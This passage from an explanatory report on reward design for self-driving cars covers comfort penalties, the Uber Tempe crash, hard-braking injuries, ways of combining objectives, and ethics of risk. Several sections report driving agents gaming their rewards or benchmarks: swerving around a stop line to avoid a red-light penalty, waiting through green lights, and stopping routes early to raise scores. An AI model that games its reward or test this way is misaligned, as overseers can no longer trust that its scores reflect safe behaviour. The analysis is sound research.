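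De Winkel and colleagues (2023) linked passenger discomfort to both acceleration and jerk, and found that it depends on the direction of the motion as well as its strength. A single penalty on the size of the acceleration does not account for direction.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the software handled emergency braking.

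The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking or more than 5 m/s³ of jerk. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator at that point. If the danger remained after that second, the software braked up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

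| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It saw an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
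| 0.2 | Suppression ended, an alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. Each time the software reclassified her, it had erased the record of her earlier movement, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*, which covered the NTSB's preliminary findings, cited the company's aim of reducing "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Neither explanation mentions passenger comfort, but the software used acceleration and jerk, the usual comfort measures, to decide when to suppress braking.

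Removing the one-second delay would not have prevented the collision. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the woman when it recognised the emergency. Braking immediately, within the braking limit of 7 m/s² and the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h. With the same braking limit but a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h.

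The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor safety risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking might be technically reasonable in a developmental system, but concluded that designing the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

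Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic.

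After the crash, Uber removed the suppression period and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h.

### Test drivers injured by sudden braking

Cars that brake too readily can also hurt people. In August 2026, TechCrunch reported on injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers, using data from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. According to Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, TechCrunch counted at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains.

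Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from hard braking, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after the car braked for no known reason. Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt stops, sometimes for nonexistent debris. In other cases, the car stopped suddenly because an internal fault shut down the whole driving system. Some Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

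Waymo responded that safety was its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles it had driven with human operators. Zoox said it took worker injuries seriously, hard braking was sometimes necessary, and the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven.

The published figures do not give an injury rate, because the companies' mileage totals are vague and may not cover the same period. They also contain little information about passengers, since OSHA's data cover workers. But they show that sudden braking can cause lasting harm, which a reward function should count as an injury as well as discomfort.

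Hard braking also endangers people behind the car. US regulators opened an investigation into Zoox in May 2024 after two of its cars braked suddenly and motorcycles hit them from behind (The Washington Times, 2024).

Richman describes a Waymo car that braked hard for children in its path, injuring its test driver, who needed 175 days off work. If the children were in real danger, the car was probably still right to brake.

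### A comfort limit that yields in an emergency

A common comfort penalty subtracts w × a² from the reward for each second of acceleration a, where w is a fixed weight. The total penalty for stopping from speed v at a constant rate is therefore w × a × v. From 50 km/h, that is 28w at 2 m/s² and 111w at 8 m/s². If w is 0.01, braking at the higher rate adds 0.83 points to the penalty. With a collision penalty of 10, the agent would brake this hard only if doing so reduced the probability of a collision by at least 8.3 percentage points. With a collision penalty of 80,000, a reduction of 1 in 96,000 would be enough.

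A realistic collision penalty therefore solves most of the problem, provided the agent can estimate the risk of a collision. If the agent treats a 1-in-1,000 chance as zero, the comfort penalty alone determines how it brakes.

Benchmark scores can contain the same trade-off. In NAVSIM's score, comfort counts for 2 of the 12 points in a weighted average, and hitting another road user reduces the whole score to zero. If nothing else changed, a planner would score higher on average by accepting a collision risk of less than one in six than by braking hard enough to fail the comfort check. The time-to-collision check, worth 5 points, will often remove this incentive, because gentle braking in an emergency usually fails it.

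A strict limit on acceleration and jerk is riskier still, because no collision penalty can override it. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, trained simulated drivers with and without strict limits:

| Limits on acceleration and jerk | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Extremes of human driving | 96.9% | 1.65% |
| Normal comfort for seated passengers | 92.7% | 2.27% |

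The drivers without limits had an unfair advantage, because they sometimes avoided collisions through manoeuvres that probably no real car could perform, with jerk more than 40 times the looser limit. Comparing the two sets of limits is more informative, and the tighter set increased collisions by more than a third. Rothenhäusler and colleagues defend hard limits because a penalty can always be outweighed, so it never rules out an unacceptable manoeuvre. They also note that a developer can choose looser limits.

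Another option is to limit braking only while the car can avoid a collision without exceeding the limit. At each step, the car calculates the braking it needs, which is v²/2d for a car at speed v and a stationary obstacle at distance d. For the pedestrian 20 m ahead, that is 4.8 m/s². This exceeds nuPlan's braking limit, so the car may brake harder than the limit allows. If it can no longer avoid the collision, it keeps braking as hard as possible to reduce the impact speed.

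The comfort penalty should still apply when the limit on braking is lifted in an emergency. Otherwise, an agent could approach every queue of traffic at full speed until the situation became an emergency, then brake hard without being penalized. Keeping the penalty gives the agent a reason to brake early.

A comfort limit that allows hard braking in emergencies will also allow it for false alarms. If one false emergency stop in 50 causes a minor injury, each false stop would cost about $850 on average, using the US Department of Transportation's values for injuries and deaths. If waiting a second to check a real alarm raised a pedestrian's risk of death by 50 percentage points, the delay would cost $7.1 million. Braking immediately is therefore better if the alarm has more than about a 1-in-8,300 chance of being real. A car with 1,000 false alarms for every real one should still brake each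 time, but it would cause about 20 minor injuries for every real emergency. Reducing that number requires better hazard detection, which changing the comfort weight cannot provide.

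## Ways of combining the objectives

A designer who has measured safety, time, energy and comfort still needs a rule for turning the measurements into a choice, and different rules can pick different plans from the same numbers. Suppose a trip is worth $10 to the passenger, time costs $20 an hour and a crash costs $500,000. The car has three plans:

| Plan | Travel time | Crash risk | Value of arriving | Cost of time | Expected crash cost | Total |
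|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 minutes | 1 in a million | $10 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $4.50 |
| B | 12 minutes | 2 in a million | $10 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| C (stay parked) | none | none | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A weighted sum adds up the columns and picks B. A risk limit of 1.5 in a million rules out B, and A is the better of the remaining two. Strict safety-first ranking picks C because it is the only plan with no risk.

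### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds the results. Most driving rewards take this form, including NVIDIA's starter reward. The form suits reinforcement learning because rewards already add up over a trip. The weights can be expressed in dollars.

In the example, the best plan changes in jumps as the price of a crash rises. Plan B is best below $1 million, A between $1 million and $5 million, and C above that. A designer who raised the price from $100,000 to $900,000 would see no change and might conclude that the weight hardly matters, but raising it by another $200,000 would switch the best plan from B to A and halve the crash risk.

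A weighted sum cannot select some compromises, whatever the weights. A plan D that takes 14 minutes with a risk of 1.8 in a million is faster than A and safer than B, so someone might reasonably prefer it to both. But at a crash price of $1 million, time and risk together cost $6.00 under A, $6.00 under B and $6.47 under D. At any higher crash price A still costs less than D, and at any lower one B does, so D never has the lowest total. On a graph of time against risk, a straight line from A to B passes through 1.33 in a million at 14 minutes. D's risk is higher than that, and a weighted sum never selects a plan on the worse side of a line between two other available plans.

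Losing plan D matters less for a fleet. If the cars follow plan A on two trips out of three and plan B on the third, the average time is 14 minutes and the average risk is 1.33 in a million, which beats D. An operator who cares only about averages can therefore do without D, although a passenger assigned plan B might object.

A reward with few terms can still have bad weights. The reward in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and deducts 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. If a parked car scores 0, driving earns more on average than parking once the agent reaches the goal more often than it crashes or leaves the road. The method also uses some human driving data, which presumably makes the agent more cautious than these weights alone would.

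### Learning under a risk limit

Constrained learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep some expected cost, such as the crash rate, within a limit d:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

The agent cannot tell in advance which policies satisfy the limit. A common solution is to deduct a penalty λ for each unit of the cost and to adjust λ during training:

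$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Here η sets the size of each adjustment. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

Suppose training starts with λ at $500,000 and a limit of 1.5 crashes in a million trips. The agent picks B, which exceeds the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes $1 million, the agent switches to A, whose risk is below the limit, so λ falls again. λ ends up hovering around $1 million while the agent alternates between the two plans. If it uses each half the time, the average risk equals the limit, even though every trip under plan B exceeds it. A designer who wants the limit to hold on every trip has to impose it on each plan separately. A planner with a list of candidate paths can do this easily by discarding B before comparing the rest.

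The final value of λ is useful because it is the crash penalty that the limit implies. In a different setting, the same limit could imply a penalty ten times higher. If the penalty is fixed instead, the agent takes more risk when a trip offers more reward, for instance when it is carrying someone to hospital.

The main practical difficulty is measuring the crash rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the crash risk is below 1.5 in a million per trip takes about 2 million trips without a crash, by the formula Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths. A car whose true risk is one in a million would crash twice, on average, in that many trips. The designer could instead limit a more frequent event, such as a low time to collision, but the agent would have reason to meet that limit in ways that don't prevent crashes.

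Selim and colleagues use a limit of another kind for their truck planner. It restricts how far a plan may stray from recorded driving:

$$p(\hat\tau, o \mid s) \ge e^{-\epsilon}\, p(\tau, o \mid s)$$

In the recorded situation s, τ is what the human driver did, o is what the surrounding traffic did, and $\hat\tau$ is the planner's alternative. With ε = 2, the alternative has to be at least 14% as likely as the recorded drive, given the same traffic. The traffic matters because driving straight across a junction is normal when the way is clear but not when a lorry is crossing.

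They cannot calculate these probabilities directly, so they train two classifiers to tell recorded drives from the planner's own. One classifier receives the plan and the surrounding traffic as input, and the other receives only the plan. The first score minus the second measures how well the plan fits the traffic, and training penalises a poor fit. In its ideal form, the limit applies to every plan, which avoids the problem of averages. But it limits unfamiliarity rather than crash risk, so it makes the truck safe only to the extent that the recorded drivers were safe.

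### Ranking the objectives

A lexicographic ordering ranks plans by the highest objective and uses a lower one only to break ties on all the higher ones. If the highest objective is crash risk, measured as an exact number, ties almost never happen, so the other objectives almost never count. A plan with a risk of 1.000 in a million ranks above one with 1.001 even if it takes an hour longer, and staying parked ranks above both because its crash risk is lower still.

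The ordering becomes useful when many plans tie on the top rule. RSS, the set of safe-distance rules, produces such ties because every plan that keeps the required distance has a violation of zero. The next objective then decides among these plans.

Censi and colleagues developed this idea into rulebooks in 2019. Each rule scores a plan by how badly the plan breaks it, and the rulebook specifies which rules take priority over others, though it can leave some pairs of rules unranked. If neither passenger comfort nor street noise has priority over the other, a smooth but noisy plan and a quiet but jerky one may be impossible to rank, in which case the planner can choose either.

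The rank given to progress is critical. Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane and the car can pass it only by crossing a solid line. If the rule against crossing the line ranks above progress, the car waits until the van is moved. A designer can add an exception for blocked lanes, but has to anticipate the need for it.

Veer and colleagues proposed a rank-preserving reward, which turns a ranking of rules into a single number. In a simplified version, each rule is worth more points than all the rules below it put together. With three rules, 4, 2 and 1 points are enough:

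| Rule | Points | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash risk of 1.5 in a million or less | 4 | passes | fails | passes |
| Reaches the destination | 2 | passes | passes | fails |
| Takes 13 minutes or less | 1 | fails | passes | fails |
| Total | | 6 | 3 | 4 |

A wins, and staying parked beats B. The actual reward is a smooth function, so a planner can improve a plan in small steps instead of testing every combination of broken rules.

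Including the risk limit in the rule matters a great deal. If the top rule were simply "does not crash", an agent that maximises its average reward would compare a slow plan worth 6 points with a fast one worth 7 − 4q, where q is the chance of a crash. It would choose the fast plan whenever q is below 25%, so it would accept almost a one-in-four chance of crashing to arrive on time, under a reward meant to put safety first. The designer could make the top rule worth far more points, but the reward would then be a weighted sum with a large crash penalty, and the designer would still need to check how high a chance of crashing the agent would accept.

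Abouelazm and colleagues borrow the structure of a rulebook for the junction-crossing reward described earlier, the one with a risk term. A collision, leaving the road or reaching the goal ends the run and overrides everything else. Breaking a traffic rule deducts 1 point. The remaining objectives sit on levels:

- progress and risk, with a weight of 1
- staying near the centre of the lane and near the desired speed, with a weight of β
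- comfort, with a weight of β²

The base weight β is less than 1, and every score is scaled to the same range so the weights are comparable. They write that rulebooks often put progress last, but that doing so in a weighted sum risks producing an agent that never moves, so they rank progress alongside risk.

The result is easy to read, but it does not preserve the ranking of the objectives. If β is 0.5, comfort has a weight of 0.25. An agent that gives up a tenth of its progress score to raise its comfort score from 0 to 1 gains 0.15 points overall. Lowering β makes such trades rarer but does not rule them out, because gains on lower-ranked objectives can always offset a small enough loss on the top-ranked one.

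### Multiplying progress by penalties

In a weighted sum, a car parked neatly in its lane can collect points for position without going anywhere. A product avoids this. Jaeger and colleagues use one to reward their CaRL agent for completing its route:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_i p_{i,t} \;-\; T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route covered in step t, and each factor p falls below 1 while the car breaks a rule. If speeding had a factor of 0.5, a car that covered 0.1% of the route while speeding would earn 0.05 points instead of 0.1. A stationary car earns nothing, even if it is well centred in its lane.

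The weakness of multiplying the reward by penalty factors is that they have no effect when the reward is already zero. A car that stops in the middle of a junction is earning no reward at that moment, so it isn't penalized for blocking the junction. Jaeger and colleagues mention that a penalty can continue for several steps, so that it reduces the reward once the car moves again.

The terminal penalty T, for a run that ends in a collision or a red-light violation, is only 1 point. It is small so that an untrained agent will start to drive. Without discounting, a car that crashes halfway scores about 49 and a parked one scores 0, so this reward fails the first test in the opening section. Most of the deterrent comes from losing the points for the rest of the route, so it weakens as the car nears the end. A crash at the halfway point loses 51 points including the penalty, while the same crash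 with 2% of the route left loses 3.

The older reward used for comparison, which had taught some agents to wait at green lights, comes from a reinforcement-learning planner called Roach. It sums separate terms for matching a target speed, position and direction, which hand-written rules calculate at every step. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the full speed reward at every step. Lights in the CARLA simulator stay red for a long time and green for a short time, so an agent that waited through a green light could soon collect the reward for the next red. Many agents stopped doing this later in training, but the finished agents still drove unusually slowly towards green lights, presumably to reach them after they turned red.

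The two rewards responded very differently to a change in the mini-batch size, which is the number of recorded steps that the learning algorithm averages for each update. These are average driving scores out of 100:

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum of many terms) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (progress times penalties) | 21 | 38 |

On many routes, agents trained on the Roach reward with the larger batch got stuck not driving, which still earned points for position and direction. By the end of training, they had begun to accelerate but not to steer. One hypothesis in the paper is that averaging over more steps reduces the random variation that would otherwise help an agent escape a bad policy.

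The two rewards produced similar scores when each was used with its better batch size. The gap between 38 and 34 is small given that scores varied by 3 and 7 points between training runs. The simpler reward's advantage is that it works with large batches, which let many simulators run in parallel. With 300 million steps of experience and a batch of 16,384, the driving score reached 64, up from 31 for a version trained on 10 million steps. The longer run took a week on eight graphics processors.

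PDM-Lite, a planner with hand-written rules, still scored 73 on the same routes. It read the type of each upcoming hazard from the simulator, which no real car could do, and applied a rule written for that hazard. But CaRL also trailed the rule-based planner PDM-Closed on the nuPlan benchmark, where CaRL scored 91.3 and PDM-Closed 92.8 with replayed traffic, and 90.6 and 92.1 with traffic that reacted.

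CaRL's training reward is also very close to its test metric. Jaeger and colleagues designed it to have the same optimum as the CARLA driving score, whereas the Roach reward has a different one. Some of CaRL's lead over the older planner may therefore come from training on the quantity that the test measures. This is a sound way to win the benchmark, but it is a good way to build a car only if the benchmark measures good driving.

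### Missing terms and changed weights

*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that shows the effect of leaving whole objectives out of a reward. The planner chooses among 16,384 possible four-second paths. For each recorded scene, rules score every path in advance, and the planner learns to prefer those with high scores. The score is a weighted average of time to collision, progress, lane keeping and comfort, multiplied by factors that can reduce it to zero if the path causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, goes in the wrong direction or runs a light.

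The researchers trained the planner on parts of this score and tested it on the whole:

| Objectives in the training reward | Overall score | Progress | Consistency of successive plans | Avoiding at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 72.0 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 98.6 |
| Safety and progress | 82.4 | 83.8 | 49.8 | 98.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 85.3 | 84.1 | 77.2 | 97.8 |

The overall score was almost bound to rise, because each objective added to the training reward was already counted in the test. The last column shows a trade-off that is not visible in the overall score. The planner trained on safety alone was the best at avoiding collisions, and each added objective made collision avoidance slightly worse.

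Some evidence suggests that the planner learned more than the quirks of its score. On HUGSIM, a benchmark with simulated traffic that it had not trained on, it completed about 42% of the route on average, compared with 34.5% for a similar planner that imitated human driving. When Li and colleagues instead trained it to copy the single highest-scoring path in each scene, its overall score was only 76.7, because many paths score about equally well and the top one is close to arbitrary.

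Changing the weights may have much less effect than removing a term. Distelzweig and colleagues varied the weights for progress, comfort and collisions in their December 2025 planner and found only minor differences in its benchmark score. Removing a term lowered the score noticeably, and removing the progress term lowered it most. Removing the collision terms did more harm in a set of difficult lane changes than elsewhere.

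Despite this result, designers still need to choose weights carefully. The tested weights stayed within reasonable ratios, and comfort never had more weight than progress. The planner also picks from up to 128 ready-made paths that already follow the lane direction and the speed limit, which leaves fewer bad options. With a limited set of paths, a weight can change a lot without changing which path is chosen, just as any crash price below $1 million selects plan B. The default settings give a collision the same penalty as passing too close, −1.5, which an agent free to choose its own steering and braking could exploit.

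The planner's assumption about who will give way had a larger effect than any of these weights, and changing the weights cannot correct that assumption if it is wrong. The planner computes the best path for itself and for each other driver in turn, over several rounds. When it planned its own path first, the predicted drivers tended to adapt to it, and when it planned last, its score dropped significantly.

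### Training with many sets of weights

A designer can wait until after training to choose the weights. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did this at Apple with a simulator called GigaFlow. The reward has terms for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying in lane, and penalties for running red lights or stop signs and for harsh acceleration and jerk. Before each run, the simulator draws a random set of weights for every car. A single neural network drives all the cars and receives each car's weights as an input, so it learns to drive under many different sets. Afterwards, a developer can enter the weights for a cautious or an aggressive driver without retraining the network.

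Random weights also create more varied traffic. Some cars drive carefully, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the flow. Each car receives only its own weights, so it has to cope without knowing how the cars around it are likely to behave.

The network trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving and outscored the best specialised planners on three benchmarks. It was not trained on any benchmark's score, so the results are better evidence of general skill than they would be if it had been. The benchmarks also use different criteria for good driving. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. The nuPlan score does not include red-light violations, strongly rewards progress and penalises hard braking, so a car can score higher by running a red light than by stopping.

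*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an attempt to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu and lists the reward weights. A driver earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches, and waypoints are about five seconds' drive apart. Hitting another vehicle at speed v loses it C(1 + 0.1v) points, where v is in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 36 km/h, a driver with C = 0.1 loses 0.2 points, less than it earns at the next waypoint. Its run also continues after the collision, because only drivers with C of at least 0.5 have to stop. Such a driver is meant to be reckless, so that the others can practise avoiding it.

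For testing, they set every penalty to the top of its range. A collision at 36 km/h then subtracts 2 points, as much as reaching eight waypoints earns, and ends the run. Even with these penalties, the network that was better at completing routes, of the two they trained, scored only 29 on CARLA's test routes, compared with 93 for GigaFlow.

Red-light violations were a large part of the problem. The researchers watched 110 of them and found that about 84% happened when a light changed after the car had crossed the stop line. Their training reward allowed this, but CARLA counts it as a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the junction. In the other 16%, the agent was reward hacking. The simulated stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line.

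Their network was about a tenth the size of GigaFlow's and trained on 57 years of simulated driving instead of 9,500, so the reward does not explain the whole gap. They are also puzzled that GigaFlow ran so few red lights, because as far as they know it modelled the lights much as they did.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (May 2026) compared a simple reward with a complex one. The simple reward covered reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and the complex one added terms such as comfort and lane alignment. Both sets of agents trained for 100 billion steps among copies of themselves. Agents with the simple reward almost never caused a crash among their own copies. Their crash rate was about ten times higher among cars that followed a standard rule-based traffic model, and longer training did not steadily reduce it. The gap between the two kinds of traffic was even larger for agents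 with the complex reward.

The agents therefore did not learn to handle unfamiliar drivers from the extra terms. However, leaving those terms out led to poor comfort and lane keeping. On nuPlan, one agent with the simple reward scored 39 out of 100 for comfort, compared with 95 for the rule-based PDM planner. The researchers got better results by letting the rule-based planner drive and switching to the learned agent only when every rule-based plan scored zero. This combination scored 92.5 overall on nuPlan, compared with 67.2 for the learned agent alone.

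They also trained agents with random weights, as in GigaFlow, and tested aggressive, normal and cautious settings. The aggressive setting crashed most often, as intended. The cautious setting crashed as rarely as the normal one but broke the comfort limits much more often, because its low speed limit and large safety margin made it constantly brake and adjust its speed. A designer who picks weights after training still has to check how the agent behaves with them. The paper notes that the work shifts from designing the reward to choosing the range of weights.

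### Raising a driving score by stopping early

Anyone who trains or selects agents using a benchmark score inherits its flaws. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) report a serious flaw they found while competing on CARLA's Leaderboard 2.0, where their car could get a much higher driving score by ending its route early.

The score is the percentage of the route completed times a factor for every infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. (Two red lights leave a factor of 0.49, so they cost slightly more than hitting a pedestrian.) Suppose a car hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10 km route:

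| Distance driven | Route completed | Infraction factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 10% | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 2 km | 20% | 0.36 | 7.2 |
| 3 km | 30% | 0.22 | 6.5 |
| 10 km | 100% | 0.006 | 0.6 |

Each kilometre adds ten percentage points to the route completed but removes 40% of the score earned so far. After two kilometres, driving further lowers the score.

In general, let L be the route length in kilometres, x the fraction completed and I the average infraction factor per kilometre. The expected score and the fraction that maximises it are

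$$DS(x) \approx 100\,x\,I^{xL}, \qquad x^* = \frac{-1}{L \ln I}$$

and if x* is above 1, the car should finish. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I = 0.43 and L = 10.3 for their own model, which gives x* = 0.115, or about 1.2 km. On routes of that length, any car with I below 0.907 gains by stopping early. That is less than one red light every 3 km, so a driver need not be terrible to benefit.

They then tried it, setting the target speed to zero after 1.5 km:

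| | Route completed | Infraction factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Stops early | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |

The score rose more than fivefold, although the driving was no better. Competitors on this leaderboard were only a few points apart, so stopping early could easily decide the ranking. Zimmerlin and colleagues point out that none of the good entries completed more than about 18% of the route, and infer that all of them stopped early, deliberately or not. The figures fit that explanation, but cars that got stuck would produce the same figures.

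The flaw depends on route length. CaRL's test routes were 1 to 2 km long. On a 1.5 km route, stopping early raises the score only if I is below about 0.51, which is a worse record than hitting a vehicle every kilometre. CaRL's training reward avoids the problem in another way, because a minor infraction reduces only the points for progress made at that moment, not those earned earlier.

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed multiplying the percentage of the route completed by I, the infraction factor per kilometre. The score is then 100xI, where x is the fraction of the route completed. This score keeps rising as long as the car drives to the same standard, but it still leaves an incentive to stop before a difficult stretch. Suppose a car drives the first half of a 2 km route perfectly and would have a factor of 0.2 on the second kilometre. Its average factor for the whole route would be √0.2,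 or about 0.45, so it would score 45 for finishing and 50 for stopping halfway.

CARLA later changed the metric. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), Leaderboard 2.1 has a new infraction penalty that strongly favours completing the route. One way to get this effect is to divide the percentage completed by a number that grows with each infraction, instead of multiplying it by a penalty factor each time. Suppose the divisor is 1 plus half the number of infractions. The car that hits a vehicle every kilometre would then score 20/2 = 10 if it stopped after 2 km, but 100/6 = 16.7 if it finished the route and hit ten vehicles.

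## Whose preferences and which rules set the trade-offs

A robotaxi is about to turn across a pedestrian crossing, and a parked van hides part of the pavement. The car can creep round the corner, or it can turn faster and save four seconds. Suppose the faster turn adds one in a billion to the chance of killing a pedestrian. At the values used earlier ($20 for an hour of time and $14.2 million for a death), it affects people as follows:

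| Who | Effect of the faster turn | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | arrives 4 seconds sooner | +2.2 cents |
| Driver waiting behind | moves off 4 seconds sooner | +2.2 cents |
| Operator, if the car earns $30 an hour | gains 4 seconds of earning time | +3.3 cents |
| Pedestrian | bears the added risk of death | −1.4 cents |
| Residents | hear slightly more noise | no agreed price |

A reward function that adds up these values picks the faster turn, even if it counts only the passenger and the pedestrian. With only those two counted, the car would accept an added risk of up to 1.6 in a billion. If the designer also counts the operator and the driver behind, the limit rises to 5.5 in a billion, although the price of a life has not changed.

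Across a million such turns a day, passengers save about 1,100 hours daily and one more pedestrian dies roughly every 2.7 years. People who ride in robotaxis as often as they walk past them might accept that trade-off because they get the saved time as well as the risk, but a child who walks to school and never takes a robotaxi gets only the risk.

A designer could give the pedestrian's risk double weight. The slower turn would then be better if only the passenger's time counted, but not if everyone's time did. The designer could also cap the risk to people outside the car, however much the people inside would gain. Both are decisions about fairness, and the data on time and crashes can't settle them.

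### Everyday driving and crash dilemmas

Much of the writing on the ethics of driverless cars is about trolley cases, in which a crash is unavoidable and the car must choose whom to hit. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, argues that ordinary situations such as crossings and left turns deserve more attention. A human driver can slow down "a bit" by feel, but software needs an exact speed. One person's habits make little difference overall, but a fleet's software repeats the same choice at every crossing, so small differences add up to a sizeable number of deaths and injuries and to changes in emissions and traffic flow.

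He accepts that rare events will eventually happen and that the software will do something when they do. He objects to trolley cases because he doubts that a car would often have both an unavoidable crash and a real choice. At low speed, hitting a wall might only injure the passenger while hitting a pedestrian could kill, so the two harms are unequal. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, the car probably has too little control left to choose. He also argues that people disagree deeply about such cases, so society needs a political compromise instead of one person's moral answer.

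In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) replies that an imaginary case can be useful even if it never happens, just as the ideal gas law helps to explain real gases even though no gas is ideal. In one of his examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and an automated car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist and killing him. If harm were all that mattered, the car would have to do this. Most people would probably say that it may brake instead, which suggests that causing a death and failing to prevent one are morally different.

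Keeling also rejects the idea that moral disagreement makes the choice of rules purely political. He argues that public acceptance may be necessary, but that a majority can endorse an immoral rule.

The two positions are more compatible than their titles suggest. Keeling agrees that trolley cases make poor instructions for software, and uses them only to work out what should count. That helps a designer decide whether a reward function should treat a risk imposed on a pedestrian differently from one a passenger accepts. It doesn't help the designer choose the number needed for the turn at the crossing.

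A car that brakes whenever in doubt still affects who bears risk. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that automated cars divide risk between road users in regular traffic, whether or not anyone programs them to. A car that moves left to pass a cyclist, for instance, reduces the cyclist's risk but gets closer to oncoming traffic. In their survey in Germany, participants' preferred manoeuvres differed significantly from pure collision avoidance, and they were willing to take on some risk themselves to benefit others. This is more encouraging than earlier surveys on trolley cases, in which people approved of self-sacrificing cars but did not want to ride in them. However, participants only moved a car on a screen, which is much easier than accepting the risk on a real road.

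Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, proposes a firmer rule for emergencies: a car should not swerve around someone in its path if swerving puts others at risk. The rule would not work for driving in general, because every moving car puts others at some risk.

### Learning the weights from human drivers

A designer can try to infer the weights from how people drive instead of choosing them. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for a reward function under which recorded driving would be optimal. In *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Koev (2026) explains that this condition is too weak because infinitely many reward functions satisfy it. One of them gives zero reward for everything, which makes every way of driving equally good.

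A common remedy is to assume that people choose better trips more often, but not always:

$$p(\tau) \propto e^{G(\tau)}$$

Here p(τ) is the probability of trip τ and G(τ) is its return. If 73% of drivers take the faster turn and 27% take the slower one, the ratio is about e (2.7), so the return for the faster turn must be about 1 point higher.

That still doesn't determine the weights. Suppose the reward function gives a points for each second saved and deducts b points for the added risk, so that 4a − b = 1. All the pairs in this table fit the recordings equally well, but they predict different behaviour at a second corner where turning faster adds twice the risk:

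| Points per second saved (a) | Points deducted for the risk (b) | Chooses the faster turn at the second corner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 12% |

Recordings from the second corner would show which pair is right if someone had measured the risk at both corners, but risks this small are very hard to measure.

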